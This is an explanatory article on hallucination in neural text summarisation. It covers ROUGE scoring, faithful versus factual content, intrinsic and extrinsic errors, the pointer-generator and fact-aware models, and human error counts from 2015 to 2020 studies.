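# Hallucination in machine-written summaries, from the first neural systems to 2026, and its effect on trust

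## What a machine-written summary is and how it can be wrong

A summary is a short version of a document that keeps its main content. Computer programs have produced summaries since the 1950s, at first by copying out sentences that seemed important. In 2015 researchers began to use neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. These programs write summaries in new words. Most of what they produce reads well, but some of it has no support in the original document (the source). Researchers call any such part a hallucination.

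By 2026 machine-written summaries had reached phones, search engines and newsrooms, and their errors had become a problem of trust as well as engineering. People who distrust a summariser can end up avoiding one that is good enough for their purpose, while people who trust it too much miss its errors because they don't check.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries

Consider a short news item from an invented town:

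> Harwick town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool, which opened in 1968. The council leader, Tom Birch, said the town could not afford the £400,000 needed to repair the roof. Ana Reyes, one of the two councillors who voted against closure, said the nearest other pool was 14 miles away.

An extractive summary consists only of passages that the program copies from the source. For the Harwick item, it might be the first sentence. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words, as a person would: "Councillors in Harwick will shut the Mill Lane pool rather than spend £400,000 on its roof." This version gives the decision and the reason for it in 16 words, while the copied sentence is 20 words long and omits the reason.

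Extractive programs often produce summaries that are too long. Johnson and colleagues' program for abstracting technical papers favoured sentences that introduce a key concept and make sense without an earlier sentence. It seemed to find the key concepts, but its abstracts were too long. An extractive summary can also mislead, for instance if it keeps Reyes's objection and drops the vote, although the article's author wrote every sentence in it.

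An abstractive program has to write its own sentences, and it can make an error each time it rewords the source. According to *Automatic summarising*, the task is hard in any case, because it requires characterising a text as a whole and judging which of its content is important.

### How a neural summariser writes

Engineers train a neural summariser on many documents, each paired with a reference summary (one written by a person). Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the words of the reference summaries.

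When the trained program receives a new source, it converts the text into lists of numbers that represent each word and its surroundings. From these it computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that the summary begins with that word. It selects one, adds it to the summary, computes fresh probabilities for the next word, and continues until it selects a marker that ends the text. (Many programs work with pieces of words, but the procedure is the same.) The probability of a whole summary is the product of the steps:

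P(summary | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | source, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given".

Suppose the program has so far produced "The pool, which opened in". The network might give "1968" a probability of 0.85 and "1986" a probability of 0.05. A program that always takes the most likely word will print the right year. Many programs instead pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes the prose less stiff, and these will print "1986" about one time in twenty. The 0.85 measures how well "1968" continues the text, given the source and the patterns of the training examples. The more probable word is usually the true one, because the article is among the network's inputs, but no step compares the finished sentence with the article or with any record of when the pool opened. Training raises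 the probability of reference summaries word by word, which, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise because training fits a probability distribution to language, whatever order the words come out in. They do not blame the word-by-word procedure itself, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They also cite evidence that a network's internal activity carries signals of whether its output is accurate, but the basic procedure does not use those signals.

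### ROUGE, the usual score

Researchers who build summarisers need a quick way to compare them, and for a long time the usual one has been ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. It counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other makes one match. In the form that appears in *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026), the formulas are:

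- precision = matching words ÷ all words in the machine's summary
- recall = matching words ÷ all words in the reference summary
- F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is higher when a program's summary covers more of what the human writer covered. A program could raise it just by writing more. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), researchers therefore also use precision to penalize very long summaries. F1 balances recall and precision. ROUGE-2 does the same calculation with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

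These formulas don't include the source. ROUGE measures resemblance to one person's summary, so a program can score well on it while getting the facts wrong. If "open" replaces "close" in a summary of the Harwick item, the score loses at most one matching word, though the summary now reports the opposite of what happened. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes the general problem that high overlap can hide a small change that makes a summary false. A correct summary also loses points when it uses synonyms for words in the reference summary, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) illustrates.

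### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source states or implies. It is factual if what it contains is true, whether or not the source mentions it. A faithful summary is usually factual too, and vice versa, but a summary can be one without the other. Suppose the Harwick reporter got the pool's opening date wrong, and it really opened in 1971. Suppose too that Ana Reyes used to teach swimming, which the article does not mention.

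| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the pool." | "The pool opened in 1968." (The reporter's mistake, accurately repeated.) |
| **Not faithful** | "Ana Reyes, a former swimming teacher, opposed the closure." (True, but absent from the article.) | "The council voted 7 to 2 to repair the pool." |

Both sentences in the lower row are hallucinations, including the true one. Under this definition, even a program that silently corrected the date to 1971 would be hallucinating.

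Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, an article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never gave the year of the election. One program's summary correctly put it in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, but the program also got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, since human writers also draw on what they know. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, report that most researchers are more cautious, because nobody can verify an addition from the source. The cautious view seems better for readers who have only the summary, because they can't tell from it that "2016" is right and "Goldwin" is wrong.

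Outside summarising, "hallucination" often means a false statement, so an answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the program answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. The paper proposes that every test state what it treats as the truth, what information the program can access, and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. For a summary, the source is normally the only authority.

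### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic, and their study made the division standard. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material found in the source. In "Tom Birch voted against closing the pool", Birch, the vote and the pool all come from the Harwick item, but the program has combined them wrongly. An extrinsic hallucination adds material not found in the source, such as "Protesters gathered outside the town hall". It is impossible to tell from the article whether that happened. Paraphrases and sound inferences are not hallucinations. A summary that says nine councillors voted is faithful, since seven and two make nine.

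Ji and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. The two definitions mostly agree, but they classify a sentence such as "Ana Reyes, the former council leader, opposed the closure" differently. It is intrinsic by origin, because all its parts come from the article, but extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the article contradicts it. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen authority, and they mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown". Two studies can therefore report different numbers of hallucinations in the same summaries even if neither has miscounted. Later researchers have divided the errors into much finer categories.

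### The word "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" entered computing more than once. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traced it along two lines, and the one concerned with text begins with summaries. Tait's 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, presented a summariser that was less likely to mislead than some of its predecessors. One of the programs he criticised was FRUMP, which matched incoming text against prepared expectations. Tait used the phrase "hallucination of matches" for its tendency to find a story that fitted those expectations, whatever the text contained. He thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce nothing and report that it had failed.

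In work on images, "hallucination" described something useful. Eric Mjolsness used the word in a 1985 thesis for producing clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a step towards cleaning up real fingerprints. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade applied it to a method for enlarging small pictures of faces, in which the program adds detail missing from the original.

The modern use of "hallucination" for text became common in the 2010s. In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) used the word for the plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs made up by his models, which generated text one character at a time. The table of definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) begins with Koehn and Knowles, who in 2017 described neural translations that were fluent but unrelated to the input. In a 2018 paper, researchers working with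 Google used the word for such translations and warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system, or give them false confidence in a very wrong translation.

Chatbots then brought the term to the public. In January 2023 the *New York Times* explained it with the example of a chatbot that might say Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, according to Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023). That year the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense of "hallucinate" and made the verb its Word of the Year (University of Cambridge, 2023).

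Many people dislike the term "hallucination". In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, and LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) object in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that language models have no perceptions or experiences. They argue that the word encourages the public to imagine a mind, while researchers can fall back on a narrow technical meaning when challenged.

Pearson adopts Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu's objection that the word "hallucination" excuses the error. The word implies that a false output is a lapse in a system that otherwise reports reality, but the same procedure produces both true and false outputs. Bergstrom and Ogbunu prefer "bullshit", meaning talk indifferent to truth. However, Pearson did not find that anyone coined "hallucination" as an excuse. Tait, for example, used it to condemn a program.

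Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list "confabulation" and "mirage" among the alternatives to "hallucination", and note that each brings its own metaphor. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan argue that "bullshit" is as human a word as "hallucination". It also seems too strong for summarisers, since training does push the network, if imperfectly, towards words that fit the source.

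Researchers have a reason beyond habit to keep the term "hallucination". Ji and colleagues explain that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text is likewise fluent, natural and hard to notice at first glance. Kalai and colleagues use the word but note that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". LaCroix and colleagues do not think such disclaimers are enough, though they concede that an entrenched term is hard to dislodge. Freire and colleagues would allow words of this kind as shorthand if writers state their scope explicitly. Research on summaries comes closer to meeting that condition than talk about chatbots does, because in that research the word describes a relation between a summary and its source, which anyone who has both texts can check.

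## The first neural summarisers and their invented facts, 2015 to 2018

Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, described the first modern neural network that wrote abstractive summaries. It only turned the opening sentence of a news story into a headline. They trained it on about 4 million pairs of opening sentences and headlines from Gigaword, a large archive of newswire articles. The opening sentences averaged 31 words and the headlines 8.

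The network used attention, a technique from machine translation. Before producing each word, it gave every word of the source a weight, and the weights added up to 1. Source words with high weights had the most influence on the word it produced. The network learned how to assign the weights from the training pairs. It shortened one sentence, about a Russian defence minister who wanted a common effort to combat terrorism, to "russia calls for joint front against terrorism".

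On the test set of a 2004 summarising competition, a tuned version of the program scored 28.2 on ROUGE-1, while the competition's winner had scored 25.1. (Researchers usually multiply ROUGE scores by 100.)

Rush and colleagues reported errors but did not count them. They printed 11 sample sentences with the headlines from both versions of their program. In one sentence, the White House had warned Iran of possible new sanctions after a report by the UN's nuclear watchdog. The basic version wrote "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work", and the tuned version attributed the warning to the watchdog. A headline for a sentence about a joint venture between Russia's Gazprom and the American company Chevron included the phrase "russian oil giant chevron". In another sample, which Rush and colleagues do not discuss, ministers met under heavy security to talk about economic and political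 cooperation, and the headline described a conference "on heavy security".

The paper treats these mistakes mainly as faults of syntax and names better grammar as a next step. But "iran warns of possible new sanctions" is grammatical as a headline, and a reader who saw only the headline would have no reason to doubt it. The mistakes are intrinsic hallucinations, since the program built them from material in the source. On the newswire test, 85% of the words in the basic version's headlines also appeared in the source sentence, compared with 46% for headlines by journalists.

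Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) raised the ROUGE scores further in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* and openly reported failures, some of which they called "comical". Their system wrote the headline "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria" for a source reporting that researchers had found a chemical in broccoli that kills the bacteria behind most stomach cancers. Another headline described the bank J.P. Morgan Chase as in line for its own top job, although the source was about two of its executives. The paper reports that good outputs were far more common than poor ones but gives no figures for either.

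Song, Zhao and Liu (2018), in *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization*, offered an explanation for some of these reversals. In their main example, the source reported that a Mozambican man suspected of murdering a prison director had escaped from police headquarters, but a neural summariser wrote "mozambican man arrested for murder". Two descriptive phrases separate "man" from "escaped" in the source. They suggested that such constructions are too rare in the training data for a network to learn, and that the network receives no explicit information about sentence structure. The summariser picked up the first few words and missed the main verb. "Arrested" probably came from the many training headlines about murder suspects.

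### Errors in extractive summaries

An extractive program would not have written "iran warns", because it does not reword anything, but it can still mislead readers by taking a sentence out of context. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) measured how often this happens in 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems made from 100 news articles. Four language researchers checked the summaries over about three months and found at least one problem in 484 of them, or 30.3%.

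One of the articles begins by reporting that most people who try to climb Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" a team from the Indian army plans to go up and collect it. One system copied the statements about the failed climbs and the army's plan but skipped the one about rubbish, so in its summary the army seems to be collecting waste because most climbers don't reach the summit.

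The annotators looked for five kinds of problem, and some summaries had more than one:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to nothing clear | 15.4% |
| A linking word or sentence fragment connects to the wrong statement | 1.1% |
| A linking word or sentence fragment lacks the statement it needs | 10.7% |
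| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

The third row covers a summary that joins "More than 200 climbers have died" directly with "to clean up the trash", but the climbers died while trying to reach the peak.

Under the strict test, a summary fails if the source does not support it. Only the first and third rows count as errors by that test, and together they affect about 5% of the summaries. Most of the other rows describe ambiguous wording. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text in which Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple. The extract "He eats an apple" is accurate only if the reader takes "he" to mean John.

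The system with the fewest problems just copied the first three sentences of each article, which usually make sense together. The two with the most problems had the unfair advantage of seeing the reference summary, and they selected the passages that gave the highest ROUGE score. Those passages often came from the middle of the article, where sentences depend more on their neighbours.

A misplaced pronoun is simple to repair in principle, because the source contains the right name. Zhang and colleagues wrote a short program that replaces the pronoun or phrase with the first mention of the correct person or thing. It repaired 16 of the 28 cases they tried.

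### Copying single words: the pointer-generator

In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) tried to combine the accuracy of copying with the freedom of rewriting. They summarised whole news articles instead of single sentences, using a collection from CNN and the *Daily Mail* that Nallapati and colleagues had adapted for summarising. The articles average 781 words and the reference summaries average 56. Each reference summary consists of the bullet points that the news site published with the story.

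See and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier neural summarisers repeat themselves and are "liable to reproduce factual details inaccurately". Their main example is an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election. He told CNN that his administration would be able to thwart criminals and others who contributed to the country's instability. An ordinary neural summariser turned this into a statement by "UNK UNK" that his administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

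Both errors involve the network's vocabulary, a fixed list of 50,000 words. "Muhammadu" and "Buhari" were not on the list, so the network could only print UNK, the marker for an unknown word. "Thwart" was on the list but rare, and See and colleagues observed that the network often replaced rare words with more common ones.

The paper's appendix gives examples of severe errors. In one summary, the football club Porto beat Bayern Munich 2-0, when it had lost 6-1. In another, a plan to give more free childcare to 600,000 children covered only 25. The ordinary network also added a reference to a UN peacekeeping force in Egypt's northern Sinai, which the article never mentions. See and colleagues thought this extrinsic hallucination most likely came from a link between peacekeepers and that region in the training data.

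Their remedy, the pointer-generator, lets the network either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. The probability that the next word is w is:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (attention on w)

P_vocab(w) is the probability the ordinary network would give to w, which is zero for any word outside the vocabulary. The attention on w is the sum of the weights at every place where w occurs in the source, or zero if it does not occur there. p_gen is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each word. A higher value gives more weight to the vocabulary and less to copying.

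Suppose that the Nigerian summary is about to begin and p_gen is 0.2. "Buhari" appears twice in a shortened version of the article, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

P(buhari) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56

The name, which the ordinary network could never have printed, is now the most likely first word. Copying also makes "thwart" more likely than "destabilize". Suppose that, a few words later, the ordinary network would give "destabilize" a probability of 0.05 and "thwart" only 0.01, and that the attention on "thwart" is 0.6. With p_gen still at 0.2, "thwart" gets 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.48. "Destabilize" is not in the article, so it gets only 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01.

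The pointer added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million, and the ROUGE-1 score rose from 31.3 to 36.4. In examples from a talk by See and colleagues, it replaced "UNK UNK" with a chess player's name and corrected "2015 rio olympic games" to 2016. They also added coverage, a mechanism that keeps a running total of the attention on each part of the source and penalises the network for returning to the same place. Coverage removed most of the repetition and raised the score to 39.5, still slightly below the 40.3 from copying the first three sentences of the article.

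### What copying leaves unrepaired

The formula handles one word at a time. It makes the right names and numbers available, but it has no term for who did what to whom. For example, the sentence "Ana Reyes voted to close the Mill Lane swimming pool" is false, even though it uses only words from the Harwick item.

See and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that the pointer-generator copied factual details correctly almost every time and that there were "no fabrications". They cited the Nigerian article as an example, but in the summary they print for it, Buhari plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, corruption is a problem for the whole country, and he promises to curb violence in the northeast. The program had merged two promises into one that he did not make. The version with coverage avoided this mistake.

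The network could still add material. See and colleagues present "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1 at old trafford on saturday" as a success because the network supplied the verb "beat" itself. The part of the article they print gives the score and the day but not the venue, and it mentions Old Trafford only when describing the manager's arrival at the club. The venue may well be right, but it looks like a guess.

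In practice the pointer-generator did little rewriting. It copied 35% of its sentences whole, while the writers of the reference summaries copied 1.3%. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks* that the model was "effectively performing extractive summarization".

Because the pointer-generator copied text from the article, it also made extractive errors, in which copied words mislead when they lose their context. An article about Porto's defeat says that such a result could make supporters turn on their team, "however that does n't appear the case" for Porto's fans. The pointer-generator's summary puts this remark right after a sentence about fans hugging the manager, so it seems to deny that they hugged him. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019) describes a summary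 in which a stray pronoun makes it seem that a dog created a Facebook page.

Copying did make summaries more reliable overall. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) reported a human evaluation of five systems in which the pointer-generator was the most faithful, though only 76.9% of the sentences it made by merging two others were faithful.

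### Giving the network a list of facts

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) addressed summaries that misstate who did what to whom. They believed they were the first to study faithfulness in abstractive summarising. They ran an ordinary neural summariser on 100 opening sentences from the Gigaword test set and sorted the headlines by hand into faithful, fake and unclear (too incomplete to judge). They then did the same with their own system.

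| | Faithful | Fake | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural summariser | 68 | 27 | 5 |
| System with extracted facts | 87 | 6 | 7 |

One of the fake headlines came from a sentence about the war in Bosnia. The return of a group of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed because the UN refugee agency, the UNHCR, had withdrawn from a joint scheme to take refugees home. The ordinary summariser wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". The first three words could mean that the Muslims' return was postponed, but the agency had not pulled out of the country. Cao and colleagues noticed that the network tended to treat the words nearest to a verb as its subject and object, whether or not they were.

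Their system first makes a list of the facts in the source sentence, in three steps:

1. A standard tool extracts facts in the form (subject; verb; object), such as (repatriation; was postponed; friday) and (unhcr; pulled out of; first joint scheme). If one fact contains all the words of another, the system keeps only the longer one.
2. The tool finds nothing in about 15% of sentences. A second program, which analyses grammar, therefore looks for pairs of subject and verb or of verb and object, and adds important modifiers. From a sentence on the Taiwanese stock market it recovered "taiwan share prices opened lower tuesday".
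3. The system discards facts of the type "somebody said", and joins the words of each remaining fact into a short sentence.

The resulting list averages 18 words, against 31 for the source sentence. Its words are about 40% more likely to appear in the journalist's headline, so the extraction does some of the summarising in advance.

The second part of the design is a network with two encoders, the parts that convert text into lists of numbers. One processes the source sentence and the other processes the facts, starting afresh at each new fact so that they don't run together. Each has its own attention weights. Before every word of the headline, the network therefore has two lists of numbers, one that represents the relevant part of the sentence and one that represents the relevant facts. It mixes them as follows:

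mixture = g × (numbers from the sentence) + (1 − g) × (numbers from the facts)

Here g is a gate, a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The average gate value was above 0.5 early in training, which favoured the sentence, but it later settled at about 0.42, giving more weight to the facts. For the Bosnian sentence, the new system wrote "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", exactly as the journalist had.

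With a sample of only 100, the usual 95% margin puts the true share of fakes between 19% and 36% for the ordinary summariser, and between 3% and 12% for the new one. These ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers were judging their own system. They also did not compare it with one that copies words, and they left combining copying with facts for later work. The result covers only headlines for single sentences, so it is not comparable with the 30.3% that Zhang and colleagues found, although they later cited it as a finding about CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

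The method also depends on the extraction tools. From a sentence about a space shuttle leaving a station after three days of "test runs", the tools extracted a mistaken fact in which the shuttle "runs". The headline avoided this error because the network drew only on the other extracted fact, but Cao and colleagues acknowledged that the headline also left out the three days of tests. For a sentence about the golfer Davis Love, the tools extracted nothing very useful, and the headline was "love in the world cup of golf".

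### A false headline with a good ROUGE score

The Bosnian example also shows why researchers who relied on ROUGE could overlook such errors. The journalist's headline, which serves as the reference summary, has five words: "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". The false one has nine: "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". They share four words, "bosnian", "moslems", "postponed" and "of". By the formulas for ROUGE-1:

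- precision = 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44
- recall = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80
- F1 = (2 × 0.44 × 0.80) ÷ (0.44 + 0.80) = 0.57

The ordinary summariser averaged 0.34 on the whole test set, so this false headline scored above its average. The score counts "of" as a match, although the word belongs to "repatriation of" in one headline and to "pulled out of" in the other. ROUGE-2 does not detect the error either. Two pairs of adjacent words match, "bosnian moslems" and "moslems postponed", giving an F1 of 0.33, compared with an average of 0.16.

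A headline such as "return of refugees to northwest bosnia delayed" would be true to the source but share only the word "of" with the reference summary. Its precision would be 1 ÷ 7, its recall 1 ÷ 5, and its F1 0.17, less than a third of the false headline's score.

A summariser can become more faithful and score higher on ROUGE at the same time. Cao and colleagues' system raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 34.2 to 37.3 while reducing the number of fakes. But training a network to raise ROUGE may improve the score without improving the summaries. In their talk, See and colleagues cited a rival team that had trained one version of its summariser only for ROUGE and another for a mixture of ROUGE and the usual training goal. The first version scored higher on ROUGE-1, at 41.2 against 39.9, but the second did better in human evaluation.

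## Counting the errors, 2019 to 2020

Cao and colleagues counted 27 fakes in 100 headlines, all written by one ordinary summariser that condensed single sentences. In 2019 and 2020 researchers began to test several systems at once, counting errors in their summaries of whole articles. The share of summaries with errors ranged from under a third to more than three quarters.

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, examined 200 news articles, each with a summary from a randomly chosen abstractive system. They found factual errors in 60 of the summaries (30%), not counting clumsy wording. In one article, a high-school teacher tackled a student who had opened fire at the school, but the summary reported that the teacher had opened fire. They thought people could make sense of some of the errors, but that many could have severe consequences if they reached readers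 unedited.

ROUGE does not detect such errors, and when researchers also had people rate summaries, they asked about relevance and fluency.

Kryściński and colleagues tested whether ROUGE might still track accuracy indirectly, as it would if summaries that resemble the reference also tend to get the facts right. They took 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles and had five people rate each one on several qualities, including its agreement with the article. The correlation between the agreement ratings and ROUGE-1 was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Using ten reference summaries per article instead of one lowered it to 0.03. The correlation was higher when they compared rankings of whole systems, but still only 0.27.

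### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues made the largest early count, in the study that divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. XSum treats each article's opening sentence, in which the journalist introduces the story, as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. Maynez and colleagues chose XSum because annotators can check one sentence more easily than a list of highlights, and because a program can't produce such a sentence just by copying.

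They picked 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one by each of four systems:

- the pointer-generator of See and colleagues
- a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words in groups and also receives information about the article's topics
- a Transformer, the type of network behind most later language models, with no training except on XSum
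- a pretrained Transformer, which started from the settings of BERT, a network that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text

They left out a fifth system, based on an early GPT model from OpenAI, because its ROUGE scores were poor.

The annotators were fluent in English and had practised on other articles in two pilot rounds. Three of them examined each of the 2,500 summaries, marked every stretch of words that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Their agreement was good, between 0.67 and 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

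| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Pretrained Transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% | not tested |

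(Some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.)

With 500 articles, each combined rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The table is still strong evidence that all four systems hallucinated in most of their summaries, though it doesn't reliably show their exact order.

The pointer-generator had the lowest extrinsic rate and the highest intrinsic rate, as one would expect of a program that copies the right words but mixes up who did what. The invented passages that annotators marked in its summaries were longer, however, averaging 8.5 words compared with 6.1 for the pretrained Transformer. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, being chosen as a candidate for mayor of London, the pointer-generator wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. This sentence scored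 45.7 on ROUGE-1, far above the program's average of 30.0.

The annotators also marked repetition and incoherence. Repetition appeared in 8.7% of the pretrained Transformer's summaries, about half the pointer-generator's rate of 17.5%. Both faults were only weakly correlated with faithfulness (below 0.07), so readers could not have judged whether a summary was faithful by how smoothly it was written.

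### Whether the additions were true

In a second round, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators use the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each hallucinated summary was true. A summary passed only if all three called it true.

Few of the summaries that contained a hallucination were still true. Of the pretrained Transformer's 500 summaries, 73.1% contained a hallucination, and only 7.8% contained one and passed the test for factual accuracy. About 89% of its hallucinated summaries therefore failed. (The paper gives the share as over 90%, which is correct for the four systems together, at 93%.) The test was strict, since one wrong detail was enough to fail a summary and any disagreement among the annotators counted against it. Even so, only about a third of the best system's summaries would have satisfied a reader who accepted every true addition. The dispute over whether true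 additions are a fault mattered little for these systems, because they made so few of them.

### Journalists' summaries also went beyond their articles

Most surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences contained a hallucination by the same standard, a higher rate than two of the systems had.

The main reason is that XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the source. A journalist who has given a fact in the first sentence may not repeat it later. If the Harwick item were in XSum, the source would be its last two sentences, which mention a council leader, a roof repair and two councillors who voted against closure. The name of the pool, the day of the vote, the seven votes in favour and the year 1968 appear only in the first sentence, so an annotator would have to mark them all as extrinsic hallucinations,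 although the reporter invented nothing.

Journalists also rely on general knowledge. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. A journalist summarizing it might write "President Obama", which an annotator might count as an intrinsic hallucination.

The combined rate therefore does not distinguish a journalist from a pointer-generator, but the intrinsic rate does, since the journalists' 7.4% was less than half that of any system. The journalists' additions were presumably also true more often than the systems' were, though Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them. A system trained on such sentences also learns to add facts, but it has no reporting to draw them from.

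### Which scores agreed with the annotators

Maynez and colleagues then tested whether any automatic score could stand in for the annotators. Besides ROUGE, they tried three methods:

- BERTScore compares a summary with the reference, like ROUGE, but gives credit for words with similar meanings.
- The question-answering method generates questions from the summary and checks whether a second program finds the same answers in the article.
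- The entailment method uses a program trained on pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that the article entails the summary.

They compared how each score ranked the summaries with how the annotators had judged them:

| Score | Correlation with faithful | Correlation with factual |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
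| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Question answering failed, which surprised the researchers. It failed partly because the questions often missed the error. In one summary from the convolutional network, a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer, coal, matched the article, so the question did not test the rest of the sentence.

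Entailment did best, but its correlation of 0.431 was only moderate. The program labelled 20% of the journalists' sentences as contradicting their articles, while the annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%. It also accepted 41.8% of the pretrained Transformer's summaries, although the annotators had found only 26.9% faithful. These errors may be partly because the program was trained on pairs of single sentences and then applied to whole articles.

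Even an imperfect score can help to choose between summaries. For each article, Maynez and colleagues used the entailment program to score the four systems' sentences, and they kept the one with the highest probability:

| Method | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the pretrained Transformer | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
| Pick the most entailed of the four | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
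| The same, after training the program on the annotators' judgements | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

Choosing by entailment made the summaries more faithful but lowered their ROUGE score, so a researcher who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. The gain was small, and more than two thirds of the chosen sentences still contained a hallucination. The method could only choose among four candidates, and often all four may have been wrong. Maynez and colleagues also warned that a system could get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails, even if that sentence was a poor summary. They recommended using entailment together with a score such as ROUGE.

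### Why one study found 30% and another over 70%

Most of the gap between the two studies comes from the articles and summaries they used. Kryściński and colleagues examined systems trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, whose bullet-point summaries stay close to the text.

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, trained the same system designs on the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection and on the BBC collection, then used the same method for both to have people judge whether sentences from the output were faithful to the article. They left out sentences that made no sense and those that a system had copied whole or cut directly from a sentence in the article. In the CNN and *Daily Mail* reference summaries, 12% of the words did not appear in the article, compared with 39% in the BBC ones.

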